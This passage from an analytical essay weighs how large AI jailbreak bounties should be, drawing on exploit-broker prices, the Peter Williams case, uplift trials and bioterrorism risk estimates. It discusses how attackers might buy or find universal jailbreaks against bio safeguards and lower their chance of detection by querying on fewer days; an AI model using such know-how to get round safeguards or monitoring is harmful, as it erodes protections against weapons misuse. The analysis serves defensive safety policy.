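| Advanced Security Solutions | Takeover of any smartphone by text message | Up to $20 million | August 2025 |

Apple announced its increase in October 2025, doubling its top award from $1 million to $2 million. Its main reasons were that stronger defences had made exploits harder and slower to develop, and that it wanted to learn about attacks like those commercial spyware firms spend millions of dollars developing. The first reason is also the reason for basing rewards on effort. Apple has paid over $35 million to more than 800 researchers since 2020, or about $44,000 each on average, which is close to what OpenAI offers for one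 universal jailbreak.

Crowdfense's lowest prices, $50,000 and $100,000 for router and firewall exploits, are only one to two times OpenAI's reward. TrendAI argues that these exploits are far underpriced for the access they give, since attackers have used a single exploit against hundreds of victims. If that is right, prices don't closely follow harm even in a market with several competing buyers, which weakens the argument of critics who point to exploit prices as a model for jailbreak rewards.

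Advertised prices are also poor evidence of what sellers receive, because they may be too high or too low. Mexico Business News' *Operation Zero Offers up to US$4 Million for Telegram Exploits* reports that Operation Zero offered $20 million for phone-hacking tools in 2023 and later cut the figure to $2.5 million. According to SecurityWeek, Operation Zero's owner, Sergey Zelenyuk, claimed that his competitors probably paid more than their outdated price lists suggested.

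Some buyers may not be able to pay. IRIS C2 advertises payouts of up to $7 million. Krebs on Security's *Felons, Fraudsters Flog Offensive Cybersecurity Startup* (2026) reports that it is run by two convicted felons with a history of creating fake intelligence companies. One of them, Jacob Wohl, claimed to have about 40 employees and mentioned government contracts, but wouldn't give details. The company behind IRIS C2 doesn't appear to hold any direct federal contracts.

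### What Peter Williams was paid

Court documents from one criminal case show some actual prices. Peter Williams worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's electronic intelligence agency, and later became general manager of Trenchant, which makes hacking tools for the US government and its allies. Between 2022 and 2025, he stole at least eight of Trenchant's tools and sold them to Operation Zero under the name "John Taylor".

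Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* reports that the executive's first contract, in 2022, was for about $240,000. A December 2023 contract promised $2 million, which prosecutors found consistent with a bounty the broker had advertised that September. In June 2025 he agreed to sell another tool for $300,000 up front and two later payments of $100,000.

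The broker usually paid part of the price after checking that a tool worked and the rest only if it kept working. In one case, Williams also agreed to provide at least three months of support for $10,000 a month. These terms protected the buyer if the software's maker fixed the flaw soon after the sale.

Together, the contracts promised Williams more than $4 million, an average of about $500,000 per tool. The documents show that he received just over $1.3 million upfront, about a third of the total, though he may have received more. Even the promised total was far below the $20 million that the same broker advertised in 2023.

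The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* reports that in February 2026 a judge ordered Williams to forfeit $1.3 million, a house, cryptocurrency and luxury goods. Williams admitted that his actions had cost his employer $35 million. The contracts promised him about a ninth of that loss, which does not include any harm to the people the tools could be used against.

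On the day of the sentencing, the US government sanctioned Operation Zero and Zelenyuk. Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets* explains that the sanctions generally prohibit Americans from dealing with either of them. Officials alleged that Operation Zero had resold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user. They also sanctioned a suspected member of Trickbot, a criminal gang that has attacked American hospitals, for helping Zelenyuk. A seller who thinks a broker deals only with governments may therefore be wrong.

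Williams had reason to know this. Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* reports that he kept selling after he discovered a South Korean broker reselling some of his code. When Trenchant learned of a leak, it had him oversee the investigation, and a subordinate lost his job.

Unlike a typical bounty hunter, Williams stole finished tools instead of finding flaws himself. He couldn't easily have claimed a bounty without explaining where the tools came from, so a larger reward might not have stopped him. His case is more relevant to the vetting that OpenAI and Anthropic rely on. He had worked for an intelligence agency and held a senior job at a trusted contractor, yet he sold to a Russian broker.

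### What is known about jailbreak sales

Anthropic pays outside firms to look for a black market in jailbreaks. The firms search for universal CBRN jailbreaks, places where people sell jailbreaks, and stolen access keys, especially those of customers Anthropic has exempted from its classifiers.

In May 2025 Anthropic judged it unlikely that an attacker would get a secret universal jailbreak from a seller. Someone would have to find the jailbreak well before bounty hunters and people who post jailbreaks online did, and sell it only to buyers who would keep it secret and not claim the bounty themselves. The attacker would have to be one of those few buyers, and would risk detection by buying it.

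This argument is reasonable, but Anthropic published no count of attempted sales and no prices to support it. The public version of its report also leaves out information that could help attackers, so outsiders can't tell whether its contractors had found anything.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that Anthropic has previously warned that a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on a black market if finders lack legitimate, well-paid ways to report it. Anthropic makes the point more cautiously in its May 2025 report, saying that evidence of jailbreaks being worth more than the bounty "may undermine the efficacy" of the programme. This implies a concern about competing buyers, but Anthropic doesn't claim there that poorly paid finders are selling jailbreaks.

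The evidence that dangerous people use jailbreaks is better than the evidence that they buy them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that Boko Haram, a jihadist group based in Nigeria, trains its members to jailbreak models for help with weapons and attacks. Some former members said they would be willing to use chemical or biological weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also mention Russian criminals who have used jailbreaks in cyberattacks. These reports suggest that demand for jailbreaks exists, but a group that trains its own members has less need to buy them.

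Neither Anthropic nor Barton-Cooper and Gleave document a sale of a biological jailbreak or give a price for one. In the Claude cases Leong described, a user looked for a less restricted model after a refusal. That is only one person, but it is what we would expect if switching models is easier than buying a jailbreak.

A lack of reported sales is weak evidence that none happen, since buyers and sellers would both try to hide them. Trenchant discovered its leak about two and a half years after Williams first contacted Operation Zero. A single private sale of a jailbreak could be just as hard to notice. A regular market would be easier to spot, because sellers have to advertise to reach new customers.

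### Why a jailbreak is harder to sell

Software exploits have lawful buyers with large budgets. A government that wants to read a suspect's messages may pay millions for a way into his phone, and brokers can advertise openly for one. A lawful buyer for a secret biological jailbreak is harder to imagine. A government that wants to test a model's safeguards can arrange access with the developer, as the UK AI Security Institute does, and legitimate researchers whose work the classifiers block can ask Anthropic for an exemption. The Crowdfense price list that TrendAI reproduces covers phones, computers, network equipment and business software, but not AI safeguards. The list dates from 2024, though, and governments might now want jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks.

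Without lawful buyers, a seller also has no established broker to check the jailbreak and enforce the deal. Williams had written contracts and a buyer with a reputation to protect, but someone selling a biological jailbreak would have to deal with strangers who might be thieves or undercover police.

#### How long the exploit lasts

Software exploits can stay useful for years. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Ablon and Bogart of RAND, a US research organisation, studied more than 200 zero-day exploits and found that they lasted 6.9 years on average after initial discovery. A quarter lasted less than about a year and a half. Those figures may be too high today, because AI tools help more people search for the same flaws.

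An exploit can still work after a fix is released, because customers have to install the fix. According to TrendAI, the company Ivanti released a fix for a flaw in its remote-access product on 11 February 2025, and a hacking group began exploiting the flaw in mid-March. The group presumably targeted customers who hadn't updated.

An AI company can change the safeguards on its own servers without waiting for users to install anything. Anthropic says it can often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days of learning about a jailbreak. Training a new classifier takes 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it takes another hour or two, but deploying it can take days. A sophisticated attack that reveals a more fundamental weakness could take weeks or months to fix.

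Anthropic tested this process on about 16,000 prompts written by outside testers. It used a model to generate variations on the earlier half, trained a classifier on those variations, and tested the classifier on the later half. The share of successful attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. This suggests that a fix can block many attacks similar to the one reported, so a seller couldn't easily keep supplying a customer with working attacks by making small changes. But the new classifier also blocked more harmless biology questions, and Anthropic expects some future attacks to avoid such fixes entirely.

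The one-to-ten-day estimate is measured from when the company learns about the jailbreak. A jailbreak that nobody reports or detects could last much longer, so its lifetime depends heavily on monitoring.

#### Monitoring and support

A phone exploit runs on the attacker's and the victim's equipment, where the phone's maker may never see it, but someone who jailbreaks Claude or ChatGPT sends every question to the company that runs the model. Anthropic uses some classifiers that block answers immediately and slower ones that review conversations afterwards. The slower ones can be more accurate because nobody is waiting for a reply.

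Anthropic expects a weapons project to need dozens of questions over weeks or months. Suppose the company has a 5% chance of noticing the jailbreak on each day that an attacker uses it. The chance of getting through 60 days of use is:

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 5%

If the daily chance of detection were 1%, he would have a 55% chance of lasting that long. Anthropic doesn't publish its detection rate, so these numbers only illustrate how much his chances depend on it. An attacker could lower his risk of detection by asking questions on fewer days. Still, a cautious buyer would pay less for a method that might fail partway through his project, or insist on paying in instalments, as Operation Zero did.

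A purchased jailbreak may also take skill to use. In Anthropic's February 2025 challenge, people who had already answered seven of the eight questions needed at least three more hours of active work to answer the last one, even with automated feedback. A buyer without their experience might have to hire the seller for support, which would mean more contact and more risk for both. A buyer who needs a model's help with biology may also be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one, whereas an exploit broker can check that an exploit opens a phone.

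#### Transfer and substitutes

A buyer might pay more for a jailbreak that works on several companies' models because, unlike with most software exploits, he can switch to another model when one company blocks the method. But more people have a chance to discover a method that works widely, and the models most vulnerable to it may be ones he could jailbreak without paying anyone.

An attacker who wants to read the messages on a particular iPhone needs an exploit for that iPhone, while someone who wants biological advice doesn't care which model provides it. He can run an open-weight model on his own equipment, where the developer can't monitor him. He may not even need to jailbreak it, since DeepSeek-V3.1 answered nearly all the biology prompts that Marshall and colleagues thought it should have refused. But a wrong answer from a model that doesn't refuse might waste months of his work.

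SecureBio estimates that open-weight models are about four months behind closed ones. If so, a buyer who can wait may soon get similar help for free. The delay will matter more if the newest closed models can do something important that earlier ones couldn't.

Free jailbreaks are another substitute for buying one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that many people who find jailbreaks publish them on X. In May 2025 Anthropic expected a highly effective public jailbreak for its protected models to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. At that rate, a buyer with a 60-day project might still be able to use a free one on up to 12 days.

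### The most a buyer would pay

These alternatives limit what a sensible buyer will offer for a jailbreak. He won't pay more than it would cost him to have someone find one, or more than the extra value the jailbreak gives him over an open-weight model.

Consider a buyer who can hire skilled finders at $150 an hour. If each search takes 50 hours and has a one in five chance of success, he will need five searches on average:

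5 × 50 hours × $150 = $37,500

That equals the break-even prize worked out earlier, because the buyer and the company are paying for the same work. It falls between the two companies' top rewards. A finder might want more to work for a criminal, and tripling her fee would raise the cost to $112,500.

The open-weight model sets the other limit on the jailbreak's price. Suppose a closed model's help is worth $200,000 to the buyer, and running an open-weight model costs him $5,000. If the open-weight model's help is worth $180,000, he gains $175,000 without buying the jailbreak, so the jailbreak is worth at most $25,000 to him. If the open-weight model's help is worth only $50,000, he gains $45,000, and the limit rises to $155,000.

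The table combines the two limits. In the last row, a search takes 100 hours and has a one in ten chance of success.

| Buyer's situation | Cost of having a jailbreak found | Limit set by an open-weight model | Most he would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can hire finders; open-weight help nearly as good | $37,500 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Can hire finders; open-weight help much worse | $37,500 | $155,000 | $37,500 |
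| Can't hire finders; open-weight help nearly as good | – | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Can't hire finders; open-weight help much worse | – | $155,000 | $155,000 |
| Can hire finders; open-weight help much worse; safeguards harder to beat | $150,000 | $155,000 | $150,000 |

The sums are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. As long as open-weight models are nearly as useful as jailbroken ones, or buyers can cheaply hire people to find jailbreaks, current bounties compete well with any likely offer. When neither is true, the most a buyer would pay for a jailbreak is higher.

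#### Buyers who can't hire finders

A terrorist group may have money but nobody with the right skills. It can't advertise for skilled people without attracting attention, and most of them would refuse. It might still meet one person willing to sell a finished jailbreak. The cost of 50 hours of work would then be a poor guide to the price, because the group couldn't have hired anyone to do that work.

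This is worrying because the people who most need to buy a jailbreak may also gain the most from a model's help. A hostile government with its own biologists and programmers could find a jailbreak itself, so it would have little reason to pay a high price. But a group with no technical members would struggle to use what it bought. Boko Haram's reported training also suggests that some groups can develop the skill themselves.

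#### Safeguards that become harder to beat

Better safeguards make jailbreaks more expensive for everyone to find. Cunningham and colleagues' bounty hunters spent 1,736 hours on Anthropic's final system without finding a universal jailbreak. At $150 an hour, that work would have cost a buyer about $260,000. If a single working jailbreak then appeared, the buyer might be willing to pay several times OpenAI's reward for it.

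On the other hand, the UK AI Security Institute's expert needed about seven hours, which would cost little more than $1,000 at the same rate. Nobody with access to such an expert would pay $35,000 for the result. The most a buyer would pay therefore depends on which model is jailbroken.

#### Selling more than one copy

The ceiling applies to each buyer, not to the seller's total income. Someone who sold copies to ten buyers at $10,000 each would earn $100,000, twice OpenAI's reward. But each extra buyer makes a leak more likely, and selling cheap copies is risky because any buyer in Anthropic's programme could report the jailbreak for up to $35,000.

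A bounty can't prevent a dishonest finder from selling her jailbreak first and reporting it later. She would collect both payments, and the buyer could use the jailbreak until she reported it. Raising the reward wouldn't remove that temptation, but paying less for jailbreaks that already appear in the company's logs might.

#### What the seller would accept

The bounty also doesn't have to match the highest price a buyer would pay, because selling a jailbreak to a possible terrorist is dangerous. Suppose someone offers a finder $155,000, and she thinks she has a 10% chance of going to prison, which she would give up $1 million to avoid. The sale is worth:

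$155,000 − 0.1 × $1 million = $55,000

OpenAI would need to offer just over $55,000 to beat the illegal sale, even if she had no moral objection to selling. If she faced a 20% chance of prison, she would expect to lose more from the sale than she gained. Rewards in the tens of thousands of dollars can therefore compete with a much larger illegal offer, as long as finders believe they are likely to be caught and have access to a programme that will pay them.

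## Whether the harm from one jailbreak can be estimated

Illegal buyers probably can't pay enough to justify rewards in the millions, so the case for rewards of that size depends on the harm a report prevents. In May 2025 Anthropic wrote that it was "not currently feasible to make confident quantitative statements" about the risk of catastrophe from AI-assisted weapons or the expected damage. Instead it identified the most likely routes to a weapon and tried to put serious obstacles in each.

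Researchers have published several estimates. But to base a reward on harm, a company needs to be confident in a range narrow enough to determine whether a report is worth $5,000 or $5 million.

The formula W = D × u × h × r requires four estimates: the loss from an attack (D), the increase in the attacker's chance of success (u), the chance that he uses the jailbreak before the company fixes it (h), and the share of that risk the report removes (r). The evidence is best for u, though Anthropic's way of counting harm doesn't quite fit it, because Anthropic compared today's attackers with ones who had only the tools of 2023. A bounty requires a narrower comparison, between an attacker who has this jailbreak and the same attacker without it, who still has everything else he can get today, including open-weight models.

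### What mid-2025 models did for novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of uplift in a real laboratory, which ran from June to August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned half to use the internet alone and half to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, with safety training but no other human guidance. The main measure was how many participants finished three core tasks that together model the work of making a virus.

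Four of the 77 people with models finished all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). One more success in the model group would have made the rates almost equal.

Models did seem to help with parts of the work. In the model group, 68.8% completed a cell-culture task, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. More of the model group also reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so models might have made success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely.

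The formula needs a difference between two probabilities, whereas these results are ratios. For the three core tasks together, the estimated ratio was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Applying it to the 6.6% who succeeded without a model gives:

6.6% × 1.32 = 8.7%

That puts u at about 0.02, with a range from −0.02 to 0.09. But this uplift is for someone who already has a stocked laboratory. A real attacker also has to obtain the equipment and materials, avoid arrest and carry out the attack, so the attacker's starting chance of success is much lower. If it were one in 10,000, the same proportional increase would add about 0.00003. The trial didn't test whether models help with those stages.

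The trial could also have missed a substantial effect. If models had doubled the odds of finishing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Some participants may not have used the models well, since 40% of those with access to them never uploaded an image. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, discusses its limits in a 2026 essay for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, during which companies launched four new frontier models. It also covered only novices doing laboratory work, not experts using AI to design something new. A company that ran a similar trial to price a single jailbreak would spend 38 times OpenAI's top reward, and the model would probably be out of date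 before the results arrived.

Models helped much more with tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The contrast with the laboratory trial suggests that u depends heavily on what is holding an attacker back, since a model can help more with a lack of knowledge than with a lack of practical skill.

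In the same study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. A jailbreak would add very little if the questions an attacker most needs to ask were as easy to get answered. But they may not be, since companies let their models answer many dual-use questions because ordinary researchers ask them too. Also, only 11% of the participants used Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released with its stronger protections.

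### Why a jailbroken model may help less

Hong and colleagues used models with the safety classifiers switched off, and someone with a jailbreak may get worse answers than those models give. In the February 2025 challenge, Anthropic scored each answer by counting details that an unguarded model often includes. The successful jailbreaks averaged 4.8 over the eight questions and the unguarded model averaged 7.0, so the jailbreaks recovered about 69% of the detail. The gap was widest on the sixth question, where the jailbreaks scored 6.0 and the unguarded model 9.6. The jailbreaks did slightly better than the unguarded model on the second question.

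Part of the gap comes from the contest's rules. The average pass mark was 4.4, only a little below what entrants scored. Entrants tended to move on as soon as they passed a question, whereas an attacker would have reason to keep going.

Some of the loss is probably real. A jailbreak has to change the exchange enough to get past the classifiers, and that can make the model's answer worse. Some methods alter a prompt so much that even an unguarded model can't answer it, and Anthropic left those out of its automated tests. How much it matters to lose 31% of the detail depends on which details are missing. The answer might be useless if the missing details include a step that everything else depends on, or nearly as good as before if the user can look them up.

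Anthropic also tested how much one jailbreak helped people. It gave 24 people with science or engineering backgrounds, but no biology experience, up to 16 hours to write a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had an unguarded model, and eight had a guarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. Biosecurity specialists then graded the plans.

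The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than the jailbreak and internet groups. Anthropic gave the jailbreak group an extra day because of technical problems, but it still did no better than the internet group. The measured uplift from this jailbreak was therefore about zero, even though the model was clearly useful without its safeguards.

With only eight people in each group, Anthropic could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and it warns against assuming that other jailbreaks lose as much of a model's usefulness. But the result shows how a bounty could pay in full for a method that gets a model to answer without making it very useful to an attacker. Anthropic's sliding scale reduces this problem.

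### More capable models

Those trials used models from 2025. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it treated the model as able to help people make known chemical and biological weapons. It decided that Mythos 5 had not reached the next threshold, which concerns novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Later that month, Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, gave only limited help to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons, though it was uncertain about this.

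Trained people may gain more than novices. In another of Anthropic's 2026 trials, PhD-level biologists scored 0.64 out of 1 on written protocols with a model and 0.37 with the internet alone, though even the best plans were not fully workable. Biologists already have some of the practical skill that Hong's novices lacked, so a model that supplies the missing knowledge could take them further. A single jailbreak can have a very low u for a student and a much higher one for a biologist, and the company cannot know which of them would use it.

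Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two forms. Fable 5.1, the form for general use, has additional safeguards in fields such as biology. At most, a biological jailbreak of Fable 5.1 would give its user the same model without those safeguards. Anthropic could estimate u by comparing people who used the guarded, unguarded and jailbroken versions, much as it did with its 24 participants. It would need larger groups for a precise estimate and would have to repeat the test for each new jailbreak.

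### From test results to expected deaths

Uplift trials don't show how many people would attempt an attack or how many would die. Righetti (2025) tried to estimate both in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, written for GovAI, a non-profit that researches AI policy. He considered only individuals and very small groups who engineer a virus to cause an epidemic.

Righetti's model starts with the number of people at each level of training. He then estimates what share of them could make the virus, what share the authorities would stop, and what share would try in a given year. He also estimates how often an attack would become an epidemic and how many people it would kill. He bases these figures on past cases of bioterrorism, comparisons with other fields, interviews with experts and a forecasting survey.

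He then asked what would happen if a randomised trial showed that a future AI system enabled an extra 10% of people with science degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and experts judged that the system helped people produce satisfactory attack plans. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting competitions) reviewed the work and gave their own estimates. The table shows central estimates, with 90% ranges in brackets.

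| | Righetti | Median of reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of an epidemic, baseline | 0.15% (0.02%–1.4%) | 0.1% (0.01%–1%) |
| Annual chance, with AI that passes both tests | 1.0% (0.15%–13%) | 0.6% (0.1%–3.3%) |
| Expected deaths a year, baseline | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 2,000 (100–68,000) |
| Expected deaths a year, with AI that passes both tests | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

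Righetti values the 12,000 extra deaths at about $100 billion a year, or a little over $8 million each. He notes that this would meet the definition of "severe harm" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. So at least one developer already considers harm in dollars when it decides which safeguards a model needs.

But setting a reward would require a more precise figure than deciding on safeguards does. With AI that passes both tests, the top of Righetti's range for expected deaths is about 250 times the bottom, and the top of the reviewers' range is about 450 times the bottom.

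His estimates can help estimate D. If an attack became an epidemic, he would expect about 2.5 million deaths (range 100,000 to 10 million). At his value per death, that is a loss of roughly $21 trillion (range $800 billion to $80 trillion). He puts the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic at about one in five, so the average loss per attack would be about a fifth of those sums.

They also give a rough idea of h. Dividing the annual chance of an epidemic by one in five implies about one attack every 130 years at the baseline, and one every 20 years with the more capable AI. Even at the higher rate, the chance of an attack beginning would be about 0.14% in any given ten-day period and about 5% over a whole year. The attacker would also need to have the particular jailbreak, which makes h lower. But these rates leave out people who would try but couldn't make a virus, so the chance that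 somebody uses a jailbreak for an unsuccessful attempt is higher.

Righetti leaves out states and other kinds of biological weapon, such as anthrax. Including AI that helps people discover new viruses raises his estimate to 50,000 deaths a year, with a range from 3,000 to 984,000. He acknowledges that any such assessment relies heavily on subjective judgement. He points to two analysts in a comparable field, nuclear terrorism, who used similar models and reached very different conclusions.

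### How far to trust the forecasts

Larger surveys give similar central figures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the forecasts of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

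Most participants thought AI wouldn't do this until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched such a team by April 2025.

The experts also put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if developers kept their models closed and protected them against jailbreaks, and the law required companies that make DNA to screen their customers and orders. The fall of 0.85 percentage points combines the effects of all these measures, and preventing one jailbreak would account for only a small part of it.

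When people have been able to check such forecasts, experts have underestimated how well models would do on tests and overestimated how much they would help novices in the laboratory. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the results of Hong's trial. The median forecast was that 27% of the people with models would finish the core tasks, about five times the true figure. Virologists did worst, with a median forecast of 40%.

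Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters for the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, defined as at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but a quarter of forecasters said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more, a difference of at least 200-fold. The definition includes laboratory accidents, so even a perfect forecast wouldn't give the chance of an attack.

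After the forecasters learned the trial's results, their median estimate fell to 0.2% and their answers moved closer together. They had also seen one another's predictions, so some of the agreement may have come from copying. Forecasters expected a fivefold gain in laboratory success to roughly double the risk, from 0.3% to 0.7%, which suggests they think attackers face other barriers too.

### Working down from the total risk

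These forecasts allow a rough check on W without estimating u and h separately. If Righetti's $100 billion a year is the harm that safeguards would otherwise prevent, a jailbreak that removed all their protection, for every attacker, would cause about $274 million in harm each day it stayed open.

The Forecasting Research Institute's figures give a lower answer. A fall of 0.85 percentage points in the chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people prevents 850 expected deaths a year:

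0.0085 × 100,000 = 850

At Righetti's value per death, that comes to about $7 billion a year, or $19 million a day. A jailbreak that stayed open for ten days would cause about $190 million in harm, compared with $2.7 billion using Righetti's figures.

No real jailbreak would do so much damage, because most potential attackers would never hear of it. If one restored a thousandth of the danger, the two estimates would fall to $190,000 and $2.7 million, and at a hundred-thousandth they would be about $1,900 and $27,000. Anthropic's $35,000 and OpenAI's $50,000 lie between these pairs, so the rewards could be too low or too high, depending on how much of the danger a jailbreak restores, which nobody has measured. Both calculations also assume AI more capable than the models in Hong's trial appeared to be.

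### Whether jailbreaking is a minor obstacle

Safeguards could also matter less than either calculation assumes. One participant in an AI safety forum discussion claimed that people can jailbreak basically any model with about ten hours of effort. A weapons project takes far longer, so the participant thought safeguards were at most a minor inconvenience to anyone serious about building a weapon. They saw at least a 75% chance that jailbreaking would remain no more than a moderate obstacle.

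Hong's participants had 156 hours in the laboratory, and only about one in 17 finished the core tasks. If finding a jailbreak takes ten hours, it would have added about 6% to their time, so the time needed won't stop many attackers who could do the rest of the work.

Others in the discussion disputed the figure. The example involved a chemical weapon, but the safeguards in question then covered only biological weapons. A member of the team behind the example accepted the correction but said the team had later bypassed the biological safeguards too. That took about 40 hours and produced a general method, which the team reported and the company fixed.

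Another participant argued that even if getting one answer took only about ten hours, the attacker would have to send many queries to find the jailbreak, which would give monitoring more chances to catch him. Someone else doubted that the attacker could tell a correct answer from several false ones.

The argument also depends on whether ten hours of work produces one answer or many. If each answer takes ten hours, two dozen answers would take 240 hours, more than Hong's participants spent in the laboratory. A universal jailbreak that takes 40 hours would be a much smaller burden. But a group that could spare 40 hours might still be deterred if it thought the company would notice and alert the police.

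Anthropic admits that an attacker might not need weeks or months of help from a model. He might quickly get a useful plan and then carry it out without the model. Monitoring would then have fewer chances to catch him, and a jailbreak that worked for only a day could be more dangerous than the company assumes.

If jailbreaking is easy, each report removes less risk. The people most worried about weak safeguards therefore have a good reason to want better safeguards, but a weaker case for paying millions for each jailbreak.

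### How much risk one fix removes

Suppose a model has ten equally good jailbreaks and each attacker knows one of them, chosen at random. If engineers block only the reported jailbreak, they remove at most a tenth of the risk, and less if attackers can find another. If the fix also blocks eight others, it could remove up to nine tenths of the risk.

Anthropic found that defending against one category of jailbreak can also protect a model against entirely new ones. In 2025, it tested new classifiers on attacks that had succeeded in an earlier bounty. The new classifiers blocked 98.3% of those attacks, compared with 93.1% for the previous system. Anthropic already knew about these attacks, so the test can't show how many unknown ones were left.

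### From $1,000 to $9 billion

The evidence leaves room for very different values of W. Two invented cases show how different.

**Low illustration:** $10 billion × 0.0001 × 0.01 × 0.1 = $1,000

**High illustration:** $10 trillion × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.9 = $9 billion

| Term | Low illustration | High illustration | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, loss from a successful attack | $10 billion | $10 trillion | 1,000 |
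| u, rise in the chance of success | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 |
| h, chance that an attacker uses the jailbreak | 0.01 | 0.1 | 10 |
| r, share of the risk removed | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 |
| W, value of the report | $1,000 | $9 billion | 9 million |

No single term accounts for the gap. At Righetti's value per death, the two losses correspond to about 1,200 and 1.2 million deaths. The higher figure is less than half his central estimate for an epidemic, so it isn't extreme.

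The values of u can also be compared with the laboratory trial. A 1.42-fold gain would produce a rise of 0.0001 for someone whose starting chance was about one in 4,200. A rise of 0.01 would require a 2.62-fold gain, the top of the interval, and a starting chance of about 0.6%.

The 0.1 for h in the high illustration is the least plausible number. Righetti's figures imply only about a 5% chance of an attack in a whole year, even with more capable AI, and the attacker would also have to use this jailbreak. Lowering h to 0.001 would cut W to $90 million, which is still 1,800 times OpenAI's reward.

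### Why the average is so high

A company that can't tell which illustration is closer to the truth might average the two. If it thought they were equally likely, the average would be about $4.5 billion. If it gave the high one only a 1% chance, the average would still be about $90 million. The average would fall to $50,000 only if the company gave the high one a chance of about one in 184,000.

The high illustration dominates because W can be billions of dollars above a typical estimate but can't fall far below zero dollars, however optimistic the assumptions. The same thing happens with each term in the formula. Suppose the true value of a term is equally likely to be ten times a company's best guess or a tenth of it. The average is then about five times the best guess:

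(10 + 0.1) ÷ 2 = 5.05

If all four terms were uncertain in this way and independent of one another, the average value of W would be 5.05⁴, or about 650 times the best guess. (This ignores the fact that u, h and r can't exceed one.)

Critics of flat rewards have a good argument here against dismissing the high illustration merely because it is unlikely. If rare catastrophes account for most of the expected deaths, a company that plans only for the typical case will ignore most of the expected harm.

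But the average depends almost entirely on the probability of the high illustration, which nobody knows, so it doesn't settle the price. Changing that probability from 1% to 0.01% cuts the average from $90 million to about $900,000. The forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey differed by more than that about the chance of an outbreak, so it is hard to see how a company and a finder would agree on the value of one jailbreak.

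The average also depends on how likely the company thinks even larger losses are. Suppose it treats $1,000 to $9 billion as a 90% range and assumes that the logarithm of W follows a bell curve. The middle estimate is then $3 million, but the average is more than $400 billion, because rare, enormous losses above the range account for most of it. A different curve could give a very different average, and the company has no data for determining which curve is right.

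Even an agreed estimate of the average harm would only show what a jailbreak report is worth, not what payment its finder would accept. The same money might also prevent more deaths if spent elsewhere, for example on DNA screening.

The formula works better for comparing two jailbreaks of the same model. Both values share much of the uncertainty about D, so dividing one by the other largely cancels it. If one jailbreak gives attackers twice the uplift and is ten times as likely to reach them, reporting it is worth about 20 times as much, assuming the fixes work equally well. A company could use that ratio to decide how much more to pay for one report than another, but, as with severity bands, it would have to choose the starting figure some other way.

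## Whether larger rewards bring more and better reports

A company that can't put a price on the harm can still ask whether a larger reward would bring more and better reports. If doubling the reward brought twice as many serious reports, $50,000 would look too low, but if it brought hardly any more, the company would mostly be paying more for reports it would have received anyway. Economists measure this response by supply elasticity, the percentage rise in reports that follows a 1% rise in the reward. The best estimates come from ordinary software bounties and vary greatly depending on which reports one counts.

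### Google's 2024 increase

In July 2024 Google substantially raised the rewards in its main bug bounty for the first time since 2013. The maximum for flaws in its most sensitive targets, which it calls Tier 0, went from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for the lowest tier barely changed. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) uses Google's internal records to compare the 18 months before the increase with the six months after it. As a check, it also looks at two smaller Google programmes whose posted rewards stayed the same. The main study ends in December 2024 because other companies raised their rewards in 2025 and AI tools for finding bugs became popular.

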